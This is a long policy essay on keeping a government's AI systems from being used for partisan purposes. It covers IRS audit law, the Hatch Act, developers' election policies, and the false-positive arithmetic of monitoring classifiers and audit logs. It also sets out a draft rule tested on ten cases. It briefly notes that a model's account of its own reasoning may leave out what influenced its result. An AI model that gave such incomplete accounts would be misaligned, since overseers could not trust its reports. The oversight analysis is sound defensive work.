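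A dispute in 2026 shows why lawyers find such a ban easier to apply. Ken Kies, the acting chief counsel of the IRS, told administration officials that their requests about audits would break section 7217, according to three people quoted in *Top US tax lawyer forced out after White House clash* (Bogage, 2026). He could give that advice without accusing anyone of partisanship, because he only had to recognise a request about a particular taxpayer.

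Kies then lost his job. Two officials blamed his temperament, and the White House said he was not a team player. Hussein (2026) reports in *Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer* that more than a dozen Democratic senators asked the inspector general to investigate. Nobody has said publicly which taxpayers the requests concerned, so outsiders cannot judge the motive, but the requests could be illegal regardless of motive.

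The same method would suit an AGI. A rule could forbid a government system from forecasting the next election seat by seat, or from compiling a profile of a named politician unless a recorded official task requires one. The system could recognise most such requests from their wording, without guessing what the adviser wanted.

### What a ban on named requests misses

Section 7217 covers starting and stopping investigations but not reading files, which separate confidentiality rules govern. Much of what Nixon's aides did was read files. In 1971, for example, they wanted to know whether the IRS was treating the actor John Wayne, a Nixon supporter, unfairly, which sounds like a reasonable question. To answer it, Caulfield obtained tax information about other entertainers, including Frank Sinatra and Ronald Reagan, who was by then governor of California, according to Time's *More Evidence*. He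 concluded that Wayne's complaint was weak. An AGI inside the IRS could have made the same comparison and given the White House only the conclusion.

The ban has another gap because it covers only requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, and an AI system is neither. If the president typed a rival's name into the IRS's audit-selection system, a prosecutor could argue that this was an indirect request to the employees who later carried out the audit. If the system also carried out the audit, that argument would be much weaker, and no employee would have a duty to report the request. The ban does not cover other agencies, so it does not stop a White House aide from asking a licensing office to inspect an opponent's restaurant.

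The phrase "any particular taxpayer" leaves room for requests about groups. In 1970 a White House aide, Tom Huston, sent Haldeman a report on the IRS's investigation of politically active tax-exempt organisations and noted that audits could produce valuable intelligence. With an AGI, a request about a group could identify people almost as precisely as a list of names.

Suppose the opposition has 400 major donors among two million business owners. An adviser asks the system for neutral-sounding audit criteria that will reach as many of the donors as possible. It suggests owners of equipment-leasing firms in four states who claim large charitable deductions. Nobody has named a taxpayer, but 300 of the 500 people these criteria select are donors. A random sample of 500 owners would include a donor only about one time in ten.

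Those figures alone wouldn't prove bias, because donors tend to be rich and rich people's tax returns give the IRS more to check. An auditor would have to compare the donors with other owners whose returns look similar. It would be safer to keep donor records out of the system and bar political advisers from setting audit criteria.

A president can also avoid making requests by choosing who runs the agency. Randolph Thrower, Nixon's first IRS commissioner, clashed with the White House over political audits and left in 1971. Tax Notes quotes Nixon as wanting a "ruthless" replacement who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". Walters, who got the job, turned out to be nothing like that. An AGI would follow its standing instructions more dependably than an appointee would follow a president's wishes. If an official added "give priority to organisations that obstruct the government's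 programme", nobody would need to make individual requests. A ban for an AGI therefore has to cover changes to its instructions as well as individual requests.

The exception for the Attorney General also matters. Public Citizen's *Letter to DOJ et al* (2026) argued in May that a legal settlement ending IRS audits of President Trump would violate section 7217, because the law names the president and the IRS has a policy of always examining a president's returns. But the Justice Department made the settlement, and its head, the Attorney General, is the only cabinet-level official exempt from the ban. A federal judge struck down the settlement in July on other grounds, holding that Trump and the department had staged a mock legal fight to justify it.

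Finally, the law depends on IRS employees to report prohibited requests. Brookings' *Nonpartisanship* cites an autumn 2025 survey in which fewer than 20 per cent of Treasury Department employees were confident they could report a violation without retaliation. An AI system has no job to lose and could automatically send every prohibited request to an inspector. The inspector would still need protection from dismissal, and officials must not be able to switch off the reports.

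### The objection from ordinary politics

Nearly all elected leaders think about re-election when they choose policies, and voters benefit from this. A president who expects to lose votes over a bad health plan has a reason to drop it. If an AGI does most of a government's analysis, a rule against discussing elections with it could prohibit leaders from considering how voters will react to a policy, which they have always done and which democracy partly relies on.

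Lawyers have had much the same argument about human advisers. Scott Coffina, who had advised George W. Bush's White House on the Hatch Act, argued at a House Oversight Committee hearing that advice on how the public will receive a policy "is an important part of Presidential governance" (*The Hatch Act*, 2011). National Review (2011) carried a similar defence of Bush's Office of Political Affairs, which had apparently worked much as it had since President Carter set it up.

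US law already accepts some political strategy work inside the White House. President Obama closed the Office of Political Affairs in 2011 but later opened a new office for political strategy. Lerner and Galindo-Marrone (2014), in *White House Office of Political Affairs*, testified for the Office of Special Counsel that the new office appeared consistent with the Hatch Act if it kept to the activities the White House had described.

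The best reply is that a leader can get campaign advice from tools the party pays for. The rule would only stop the state's AGI from answering questions such as which seats the party would lose over a fuel tax. A president could still think about re-election and ask a party strategist the same questions. The party's tools might be less capable, but the opposition could buy the same ones.

Richard Painter, who had been the chief ethics lawyer in the same White House as Coffina, went further at the 2011 hearing. He wanted to ban partisan political activity by everyone in the executive branch except the president and vice president, partly because, he said, lawyers found it extremely difficult to separate official events from political ones. Banning partisan activity by an AGI is easier to justify than Painter's proposal because it takes no political rights away from employees.

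Using two separate systems does create problems. Painter warned that staff who send an official email through a political account risk losing a record the law requires them to keep. A president who discusses a tax with the party's AI could similarly lose the record of why the government chose that tax. Coffina complained that closing the political office had moved its work to Obama's campaign headquarters in Chicago, where Congress could see less of it. Secrecy is also at risk, because the party's staff, and perhaps a vendor, could learn about an unannounced tax from the president's questions.

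The government could manage most of this by archiving any party advice that the president uses in an official decision, and by keeping confidential documents out of the party's system. The president could still describe a plan to that system in general terms, as presidents presumably do with human strategists, but the party's forecast would be less exact.

The state's AGI should still answer many questions that have political consequences. If a minister asks when a sales tax increase should begin, it can explain that shops need three months to change their prices and that a January start would simplify the accounts. It can also estimate how many people support the increase and explain why others oppose it, even though a campaign could use the answer. It should not recommend waiting until the week after the election to avoid angering voters before they vote. A minister can think of that without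 help, so the ban takes little away from ordinary politics, but it does rule out the forecast of the nine seats, which is far more precise than anything a minister could guess.

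## How reliably an AI system can apply the rule

A government's AI system could recognise a request for a seat-by-seat election forecast from its wording alone. Most requests that touch on politics are less obvious. Developers could write the rule into a model specification and train the system to follow it, so that the system judges each request itself. Alternatively, a separate monitoring program could read every request and either block it or flag it for review. Both approaches will encounter cases the rule's drafters didn't foresee and will make mistakes.

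### Three ways to settle an unclear case

Suppose the rule forbids helping a party except "in carrying out an official duty". Three weeks before an election, the finance minister asks the ministry's AGI to estimate what the opposition's manifesto would cost. Voters would benefit from a sound estimate, and few institutions could produce a better one, but the minister will use any large number in the campaign.

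In Forethought's 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss three ways for an AI system to handle such a case. One is to infer what the rule's author meant, as a sensible employee would. This is risky because authors can have intentions that no one else could find in the text. If lawyers in the president's office wrote the rule and privately hoped it would exempt requests like this one, a system good at inferring intentions would act on that hope, even though the legislators who approved the text would never have agreed to it.

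The system could instead predict how an appointed committee would rule. An electoral commission might allow the estimate if the ministry published it and offered the same service to every party. The researchers find this approach natural for laws, because courts already interpret them, but they warn against complete deference. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would probably not support it, but an AGI trained to accept every ruling would. The researchers suggest predicting what the committee would decide in good faith, but admit this is less well defined.

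Finally, the system could choose a reasonable reading of the text without consulting anyone's views. Nobody would then control the answer, but the system might accept a loophole. If the law requires the ministry to estimate the cost of every bill before parliament, an ally of the minister could introduce the manifesto as a bill, and the ministry would have an official duty to estimate its cost. Developers could train the system to reject unreasonable readings, but the researchers expect those judgements to become difficult quickly.

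For election rules, having the system predict how a committee would rule seems the best starting point. Many countries have a court or commission that already rules on election disputes, so auditors can compare the system's predictions with real decisions. A short list of acts that no ruling may permit would limit the harm a captured committee could do.

Some predictions will still be wrong. *Traditional and Computational Canons* describes an experiment in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers interpreted the disputed words in 180 legal cases. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading. The courts had chosen that reading in four cases out of five, so a system that always predicted it would have been wrong in the other fifth. Such a system would do better on routine requests, but those don't need a committee to decide them.

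### Testing the wording in advance

Whichever method a government chooses, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to search for edge cases beforehand, including absurd and controversial ones. They would test the written rule and the trained model separately, because the rule can omit a case and the model can fail to follow a clear rule. They also want several independent groups to do the testing.

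Some evidence suggests that drafters can find unclear wording before it causes a dispute. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* describes a project that used AI to score the written rules of prediction-market contracts, which determine when a bet pays out. The scores covered ten possible flaws, such as failing to name a source that settles the facts. A model trained on those scores did far better than chance at predicting which contracts people would dispute. A similar check might have caught the unclear phrase "political benefit" in the rule against political gain.

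Testers could give the same 10,000 invented requests, each worded in several ways, to different AI models and to people from different political parties, and ask whether the rule prohibits each one. The drafters should rewrite the rule where the answers differ. Agreement would show only that the wording is clear, because a clear rule can still permit uses that it should prohibit.

### How well machines recognise political content

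Social media platforms have years of experience identifying political advertisements. Facebook required advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics or "social issues", and used automated systems, with some human help, to find undeclared ones.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. Among undeclared ads that were already running, Facebook flagged about 73,000 as political and missed about 117,000 political ones. The researchers checked 300 of the flagged US ads by hand and judged that 55 per cent were not political, a precision of 0.45. They put Facebook's recall, the share of political ads that it flagged, at 0.22.

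Even the figure of 0.45 is generous, because it counts as correct the ads that the researchers couldn't agree on. Of the 300 ads, they agreed that only 65 were political and couldn't agree on 69. One difficult type was a property listing that happened to show a candidate's yard sign. Other errors had nothing to do with the definition. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Ford dealer's ad for new cars that Facebook had labelled political.

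The audit left out ads that Facebook blocked before they ran. These were probably the easier cases, so Facebook's overall record was better than the audit's figures suggest. But in some countries, Facebook missed ads from clearly political pages up to 53 times as often as in the United States. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites a separate estimate that Facebook's owner, Meta, failed to detect 92.3 per cent of undeclared political ads in the European Union.

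Language models do much better on ordinary political content. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 250 political and 250 non-political posts before using it to sort about 187 million posts. The model classified 97 per cent of the test posts correctly. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model matched an existing set of labels for attacks on opponents better than human coders did. But some models tend to label too much content as political. When *Beyond the Link* (2025) tested several models on news articles, Llama labelled noticeably more of them political than people did.

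Accuracy is harder to measure when people disagree about the right answer. Researchers often report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three researchers in the Facebook audit scored 0.81. Thirteen people who labelled negative campaigning in the same 150 British posts scored 0.46. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), annotators who labelled the political position of 1,000 arguments scored 0.305, and all three annotators agreed on just under half of the labels. Agreement between people and models fell sharply when the researchers included ambiguous arguments.

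A rule on partisan use requires a judgement more like the last two. It is fairly easy to tell whether a text mentions politics, but often debatable whether a ministry's request serves the ministry or the party. If three careful people split two to one on a request, a model that agrees with the majority is marked correct, even though the question may have no settled answer.

Giving a model the full text of a rule may not help much either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) tested two small models on finding hidden advertising, and both were accurate overall. Including the full regulations in the prompt made their explanations seem more helpful but did not guarantee better decisions. The models also misidentified the signs of advertising most often in undisclosed ads, which regulators most need to find.

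The closest test of an election rule comes from the developer Anthropic, whose *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports results on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8 per cent. In longer simulated conversations that imitated covert influence operations step by step, the figures were 94 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 90 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

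These results are good, but they measure compliance with a different rule. Anthropic counts creating campaign content as legitimate, so a model that wrote a president's campaign leaflet on a government account could be correct under Anthropic's rule. A government would need its own test, with requests that differ only in whether they serve an official task.

### When prohibited requests are rare

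A test with equal numbers of lawful and prohibited requests also doesn't show how a classifier performs when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose a government's AGI receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rule. That makes 1,000 prohibited requests and 9,999,000 lawful ones. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds catches 990 of the prohibited requests. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones, or 99,990, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

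This depends mainly on how often the classifier wrongly flags a lawful request. Catching more prohibited requests would barely change it, because the classifier misses only ten.

| Lawful requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per day | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 91% |

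A small test cannot show which row a system belongs in. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 lawful request in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of handling 300 lawful requests without an error. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run about 30,000 lawful requests without an error.

If every flag led to a refusal, the classifier in the first row would block about 100,000 pieces of lawful government work a day. Automatic refusal therefore suits only prohibited acts that are easy to recognise and that lawful requests seldom resemble, such as forecasting the next election seat by seat.

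If people review the flags later instead, at five minutes each, 100,980 flags would occupy about 1,050 full-time reviewers. A second classifier, equally accurate and independent of the first, could recheck them and leave about 980 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, which about 21 people could review. But two similar models will often make the same mistakes, and then the second check removes far fewer errors. The second check would help more if it used different information, such as whether the official had a scheduled hearing.

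Reviewers can also group flags by official. Suppose each official makes 200 requests a month. An honest official would receive about two wrong flags. An adviser who used 40 of their requests for campaign work would receive about 41 flags in all, which would stand out even though no single flag proved much. Press officers write about policy all day and will attract more wrong flags than engineers, so reviewers should compare people who do similar jobs.

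The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 per cent of the use of its products in 2024 and just over 1 per cent in the weeks before the US election, but much of that was presumably lawful, and few of the users worked for a government. The rate would also depend on how honest the government was. If a governing party ran its campaign through the state's AGI and 1 request in 100 broke the rule, the same classifier would catch 99,000 prohibited requests a day and wrongly flag 99,000 lawful ones. Half its flags would be correct, and the daily number of flags would nearly double, which should itself prompt an investigation.

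Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that reviewing requests later helps mainly when a misuser needs many answers from the system. A campaign of personal letters needs millions of answers, but a strategist who wants to know which nine seats are at risk needs only one, and will already have it when a reviewer finds the request a week later.

### What current rules prohibit

AI developers' election policies differ mainly in whether they forbid all campaigning or only dishonest campaigning. Anthropic's 2024 rules banned promoting candidates or parties. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, because users had found that the broader ban also blocked policy research and civic education.

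Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, prohibits fake accounts, hidden sponsorship, false information about candidates or voting, and using deception or intimidation to suppress turnout. It no longer lists voter targeting as a separate offence. It does ban illegal uses, which would cover an employee's Hatch Act violation, but this ban would have the same gaps as that law.

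OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, keeps the company's ban on mass campaign messages, including honest ones, and its exception for internal planning.

Other companies have published less. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Google's election statement did not discuss specific safeguards against deceptive content from its Gemini model, and found no clear election policy at xAI. A government that disliked one vendor's restrictions could therefore choose another. It might also negotiate, since Anthropic's policy allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Such a contract could explicitly forbid partisan use, but it could also relax the public rules, and outsiders may never see it.

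The US government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements an order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to put these principles into their contracts and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) has since included the requirement in its own procurement guidance.

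| Use by a government | Anthropic's public policy | OpenAI's public policy | Federal neutrality requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local accounts praise a minister | Prohibits | Prohibits | Does not address |
| Truthful, signed letters urge millions to back the governing party | No specific ban | Prohibits | Does not address |
| The system decides which voters get which campaign letter | No specific ban | Prohibits | Does not address |
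| An adviser gets a private seat-by-seat forecast | No specific ban | Allows | Does not address |

The neutrality requirement does not cover these uses because it regulates how the model answers, whereas partisan use depends on whom the answers help. A perfectly neutral model would give the governing party and the opposition equally good campaign advice, but it would still help only the governing party if no one else could use it.

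The wording also permits openly partisan work. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A press secretary who asks for an attack on the opposition has prompted the judgement, so the exception applies. This exception is reasonable for a general-purpose tool, since a neutral model that could not summarise a party's case would be of little use.

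Tests of neutrality have the same limit. Anthropic scores its models on whether they treat views from across the political spectrum with equal care. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent. These scores don't measure who uses the models, so they would be the same if every user belonged to one party.

The requirement does help when a vendor's engineer secretly adjusts a government model to favour a party, which the Hatch Act mostly does not cover. Agencies may ask vendors for the standing instructions given to a model and for the results of bias tests, and they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. But the requirement exempts national security systems. The budget office encourages agencies to apply it to those systems anyway. The requirement lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

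### Training the system to follow the law

Another proposal, law-following AI, would train government systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. If an aide asked the system to write a fundraising email for the president's party, it would refuse because the aide may not lawfully do that work on duty.

The later Forethought post supports the idea but lists basic open questions: which laws the system should follow, how it should decide whether an action would probably break one, and where the law should require such training. The second question involves choosing how likely a violation must be before the system refuses. A system that refused at a 5 per cent chance of illegality would block much lawful work, while one that waited for 95 per cent certainty would carry out nearly every doubtful request. The system could refuse clear violations and send doubtful requests for approval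 or review.

A law-following system also has the same gaps as the law. The Hatch Act doesn't bind the president, so a system that followed it exactly would have no reason under that Act to refuse the president's request for campaign letters. Forethought's 2025 report makes a similar point about coups, that some dangerous acts may be legal and need separate prohibitions.

The system would have little official guidance on how to apply existing rules to AI. The Office of Special Counsel's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the office to checking that agencies use AI lawfully when a claim within its jurisdiction involves AI, but gives no test for when an AI system's work counts as political activity. Congress would do better to write the prohibited uses into law than to leave each system to derive them from rules about employees and working hours.

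### Logs as evidence of purpose

A log can show what came before a request. In the heating-subsidy example, it might show that the official who wanted votes asked for the vote forecast at 10:05 and ordered the letters at 10:20.

That sequence gives an investigator a specific question to ask, but it isn't proof, because the official might have planned the letters for weeks. An honest official should be able to point to an earlier plan. To be useful in this way, a log has to include the request, the system's standing instructions, the data it consulted, the drafts it rejected and the final answer. If the system considered three mailing lists and the official chose the one with the most marginal districts, the log would reveal that choice only if it included the rejected lists. The system's explanation of its reasoning is weaker evidence, since it may leave out what influenced the result.

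If these logs became federal records, as the later Forethought post proposes, agencies would have to preserve them, and officials could not lawfully delete them as routine computer files. The proposal would need to cover the White House separately, because a different law, the Presidential Records Act, governs the records of the president and the president's close staff.

Contracts that forbid the vendor to retain data need not prevent this, because the government can keep the logs itself, preferably in an archive that the officials using the system cannot alter. But the government would then hold any evidence against itself. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to examine such material, and that much of it is secret in military and intelligence work. An inspector or a court would need a right to see the logs without the president's consent.

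Complete logs would also contain tax details, medical histories and the private questions of millions of citizens. Searching them for partisan requests could create the collection of personal information that a governing party would most like to have. An automated reviewer could search the logs where they are stored and release only the flagged requests, with citizens' names removed. Even then, the logs would cover only what people told the system, so a minister and an adviser could agree on a campaign purpose in person and then type a request that mentioned only heating.

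## A draft definition tested on ten cases

Developers cannot train a system to follow a rule, or build a monitor to check compliance, until somebody has written the rule down. The illustrative draft below combines wording from existing rules on elections and public money with changes meant to close their known gaps. No legislature has considered it, and its numbers are judgements that a real drafter would have to defend.

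### The wording and its precedents

> 1. People. This rule binds everyone who can instruct the system, set its standing instructions or alter it, including the head of government, ministers, officials, contractors and the vendor's staff.

The Hatch Act exempts the president and leaves out most contractors, so this clause follows broader models. The *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* (2016) cover elected politicians as well as civil servants. They come from the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR, two bodies that advise European governments on constitutions and elections. In Wales, according to the Welsh Government, the first minister invites the whole cabinet to follow guidance on elections, which is weaker than requiring them to follow it.

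A disciplinary board cannot easily dismiss a head of government, so part of the penalty has to fall elsewhere. The European guidelines suggest cutting public funding for a party that deliberately benefits from misuse and, in extreme cases, annulling an election result that the misuse may have changed.

> 2. Resources. The rule covers every AI system the government owns, leases or directs, and anything a system derives from nonpublic government data. It applies to each task separately. A trivial use of computing time does not break the rule unless it involves nonpublic data or a model the public cannot use.

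The phrase "owns or leases" comes from the US rule on driving voters to the polls in government vehicles. California already counts polling, research and computer use as campaign costs. Treating each task separately avoids the result in GAO's Education Department case, where an improper item cost too little to matter. The allowance for trivial use never applies if only the government can use the AGI.

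> 3. Forbidden acts. Nobody may use the system to:
>
> (a) write, test or send material that urges a result in an election or ballot measure;
>
> (b) predict how any person will vote, or use party or expected vote to decide whom to contact, what to tell them or whom to serve;
>
> (c) forecast election results by seat, forecast the votes that a government action would win, or advise on how to win an election;
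>
> (d) compile a file on a politician or party donor, unless a recorded official task requires it;
>
> (e) start, stop or steer an investigation of a particular person at the request of an elected politician or a politician's adviser; or
>
> (f) send the public a message that hides its government source.

Most of this list has a close precedent. California's courts treat an implied appeal for votes as campaigning, the Office of Special Counsel charged a FEMA supervisor over the skipping of homes with Trump signs, and section 7217 bans requests for audits of particular taxpayers. The last item comes from GAO's rule on covert propaganda. Forethought would go further on concealment, recommending that a system's model specification contain no instruction to influence people subtly and that anyone who talks to the system be able to read the specification.

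The ban on forecasts has the weakest legal support, since US law tolerates some political strategy work inside the White House. An Austrian case illustrates the potential for abuse. JURIST's *Austria court acquits former Chancellor Sebastian Kurz of giving false statements* (2025) mentions a separate, unproven allegation that Kurz used public money for polls that exaggerated his support. Lindorfer (2026), in *ÖVP-Inseratencausa*, reports that prosecutors received a first, 1,435-page evaluation of the seized data almost five years after the searches. Prosecutors investigating paid polls can at least trace the payments, but there might be none if a ministry ran its own forecasts on an AGI.

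> 4. Purpose. Nobody may use the system for anything else whose objective is to promote or oppose a party, candidate or party-linked group, or for an item that no official task explains. The system must not adopt such an objective by guessing what an official would like.

The first phrase closely follows the definition of "political purpose" in the eCFR regulations. Two European versions are narrower. The Welsh guidance concerns activities "designed primarily to influence the outcome of the election", which could excuse an official whose secondary reason was to win votes. The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It does not cover official information unless the message is "liable and designed" to influence votes or legislation. An investigator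 would have to show both a likely effect and an intention, and likely effects on votes are very hard to estimate. The regulation's list of evidence is more useful, and includes the message's content, language, timing, target audience and objective.

> 5. Safe harbours. The system may always do the following, if it keeps a full log and labels its public messages as the government's:
>
> (a) tell everyone entitled to vote how, when and where to do so;
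>
> (b) tell people about a benefit, service or duty under current law, choosing recipients by need and naming no politician or party;
>
> (c) answer factual questions from the public, candidates and parties on equal terms;
>
> (d) estimate a policy's effects on broad groups and its reception among them;
>
> (e) warn people of immediate danger.

A safe harbour overrides the purpose clause but not the list of forbidden acts. This gives a workable result in the case where an official orders heating-subsidy letters after seeing a forecast of the votes they would win. Households still get the letters, as long as the minister's photograph is removed, but the official breaks the rule by asking for the forecast.

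California's regulation has a similar list of exceptions. For example, an agency may announce its position on a ballot measure at a public meeting or file an argument for the official voter pamphlet. The Fair Political Practices Commission also exempts any communication "clearly and unambiguously authorized by law". The draft omits this exemption because a governing majority could pass a law authorising its own campaign.

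> 6. During the last 90 days before a national election, the system may not write new arguments for government policies, analyse another party's policies or estimate their cost, or run a publicity campaign. Every official notice must use one approved common text. Nobody may prepare material earlier to avoid this clause.

Most of this wording comes from Britain. The UK government's *General Election Guidance 2024* (2024) told officials not to devise new arguments for the campaign, estimate the cost of the opposition's policies or comment on those policies. It also told them to postpone new advertising campaigns and pause existing ones. Officials could still check a minister's statements for accuracy, and they aimed to answer any candidate's enquiry within 24 hours.

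The 90-day period is a compromise between the British restrictions, which began on 25 May, 40 days before the vote, and Germany's period of restraint, which lasts about six months. The clause covers only national elections because some countries vote on something almost every month. The UK government's *May 2026 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* (2026) likewise let national ministers carry on largely as usual, with particular care, because those elections could not remove the national government.

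> 7. Doubtful cases. An exception to clause 6, or a use that the other clauses leave in doubt, needs the consent of four members of a five-member panel. No single party may control the appointment or dismissal of the panel's members.

The European guidelines recommend a body that can advise during an election on what counts as campaigning. The panel would give that advice about uses of the AGI, but it could not grant exceptions to the list of forbidden acts.

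### Ten cases

| Proposed use | Result under the draft | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A polling-place reminder | Allowed | It must go to everyone entitled to vote |
| A benefit letter naming the president | Allowed without the name | The name does not help anyone claim |
| A rebuttal of a candidate's false claims | Allowed in part | It may correct facts people need but not criticise the candidate |
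| A vaccination campaign that one party opposes | Allowed, with limits before an election | In the last 90 days it needs the panel's consent and a common text |
| A policy speech in election month | Fact-checking only | The minister can write the arguments with the party's own tools |
| A forecast of seats | Forbidden | No official task needs one |
| A file on a rival accused of a crime | Allowed for investigators only | The complaint came first, no politician asked for the file, and it stays with investigators |
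| Outreach concentrated in contested districts | Allowed if need explains it | A rerun without electoral data must give the same list |
| Defence against foreign election interference | Analysis allowed | The panel must consent to a public statement before the vote |
| Redrawing electoral districts | Allowed without election forecasts | The system may draw maps but not predict who would win |

The polling-place reminder is easy to allow, although a test based on effects could forbid it because higher turnout may help one party. The EU regulation exempts official messages that explain how to vote or simply encourage participation.

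Britain's approach to speeches would also suit an AGI better than a ban on political speech. Under the 2024 guidance, a minister who adds party argument to an official letter must send it on party notepaper. For a speech, the equivalent is to draft the political passages on a system the party pays for.

### A candidate's false claim

Suppose a candidate announces three weeks before the vote that the state health insurance programme will stop covering insulin in January. The claim is false, but some of the 300,000 people who buy insulin through the programme may start rationing what they have. The health ministry has an official reason to respond, and any response will embarrass the candidate.

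Under the draft, the system could tell every insulin user that coverage continues after January, but it could not call the candidate a liar or explain why the minister's health policy is better. The minister could make those political arguments at a party event.

If the candidate instead makes a false claim about the government's general record, such as that unemployment has doubled, nobody will miss a dose of medicine by believing it. The statistics office can keep publishing the figures and answer questions about them, but the system should not send millions of corrections. Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* draws a comparable line. It covers official warnings about threats to an election and rules out using them to answer ordinary campaign debate.

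The harder problem is choosing which claims to correct. An AGI could read everything every candidate says and find 40 false claims that might cause people to miss a service. If it corrected 18 of the opposition's 20 claims and 3 of the governing party's 20, the pattern would be partisan even if each correction were proper. The ministry should therefore decide in advance what triggers a correction, such as how many people a claim has reached and what they could lose by believing it. Auditors can then compare how the system treated each party's claims.

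The draft gives a bad result in this case if patients trust the candidate more than the ministry. A bare statement that coverage continues may not convince them, and a direct rebuttal might work better. Allowing rebuttals by name would help some of these patients, but it would also let a government attack opponents whenever it could find a false claim that affected a service.

### Foreign interference

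An intelligence agency asks the AGI to trace thousands of accounts that praise an opposition candidate and appear to be under foreign control. The draft allows this, because protecting an election from foreign governments is a proper task and tracing the accounts does not require predicting anyone's vote. But the agency may not secretly post replies to its own citizens, as South Korea's did in 2012.

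Deciding whether to tell the public is much harder. An announcement ten days before the vote would damage the candidate, who may have had nothing to do with the accounts, but staying silent would let the foreign government continue.

Canada gives this decision to five senior civil servants, including the prime minister's national security adviser and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. They consider how far the interference threatens a free and fair election, how it affects the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. If they decide to warn the public, the prime minister and the other major party leaders first receive the same briefing.

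The threshold is deliberately high. An official told HuffPost Canada in 2019 that too many announcements would themselves disrupt the election. The panel makes an announcement only if its members reach consensus.

Canada later put more weight on milder steps. Under the government's *Guidance for Panel members for the implementation of the Cabinet Directive*, issued for the 45th general election, the panel is asked to consider whether agencies could warn the affected candidate, contact social media companies or issue a more limited public notice. The guidance also bars partisan considerations from the panel's decisions and provides for a report after the election.

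The same steps would suit an AGI, with two changes. All five Canadian panel members work under the government of the day. That may be acceptable where the civil service has a strong tradition of neutrality, but a country whose leaders can replace senior officials at will would need outsiders on the panel. The panel should also see what the AGI was asked to search for. If the agency asked it only for foreign accounts that support the opposition, even accurate results would give a misleading picture of the interference.

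### New electoral districts

The people who draw electoral districts can change who wins without changing any votes. Suppose 200 of 500 voters support party A, and the voters are divided into five districts of 100. If the map puts 60 of party A's supporters in each of three districts and ten in each of the other two, party A wins three of the five seats with 40 per cent of the vote.

It is unclear whether a rule on partisan use should cover drawing electoral maps. The European guidelines count drawing constituencies as part of the electoral process. But according to a note in the guidelines, a majority that changes the electoral system for its own benefit is not misusing administrative resources, although doing so goes against other standards. In the United States, state legislatures openly draw maps for partisan advantage. *Trump started a redistricting war* (Stella, 2026) reports that over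 10 per cent of US residents now live in a different congressional district after redistricting between censuses.

The draft would stop a majority from asking the AGI for the map that wins it the most seats, but the AGI could still help rig the map without breaking the rule. The majority could ask it for 10,000 maps with compact districts and equal populations, score them on the party's own software and enact the most favourable one.

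The draft also stops an independent commission from checking whether a map is fair, because the check requires estimating how many seats each party would win under it. In the example above, nobody could tell without election results that party A gets 60 per cent of the seats with 40 per cent of the vote. The draft performs worst on this case because it prevents the fairness check while permitting the manipulation.

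One repair would be to let only an independent commission request seat forecasts for proposed maps, and to require it to publish every map and forecast it received. But the system could then no longer refuse every request for a seat-by-seat forecast. It would have to verify who was asking, and all the parties could use the published forecasts in their campaigns.

Another option is to have the parties draw the districts competitively, without an independent commission. Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, describe a procedure in which one party divides the state into districts. The other party freezes one district and redraws the rest, and they alternate until every district is frozen. Each party tries to gain an advantage, but the procedure limits how many seats either can win and how far either can pack a chosen group into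 one district. According to *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024), the party that moves first gains a significant advantage when there are few districts.

If only the governing party had an AGI to plan its moves, the procedure would probably lose much of its fairness in practice. This is a good reason to give both parties the same system for the task.

### Forbidding, approving and sharing

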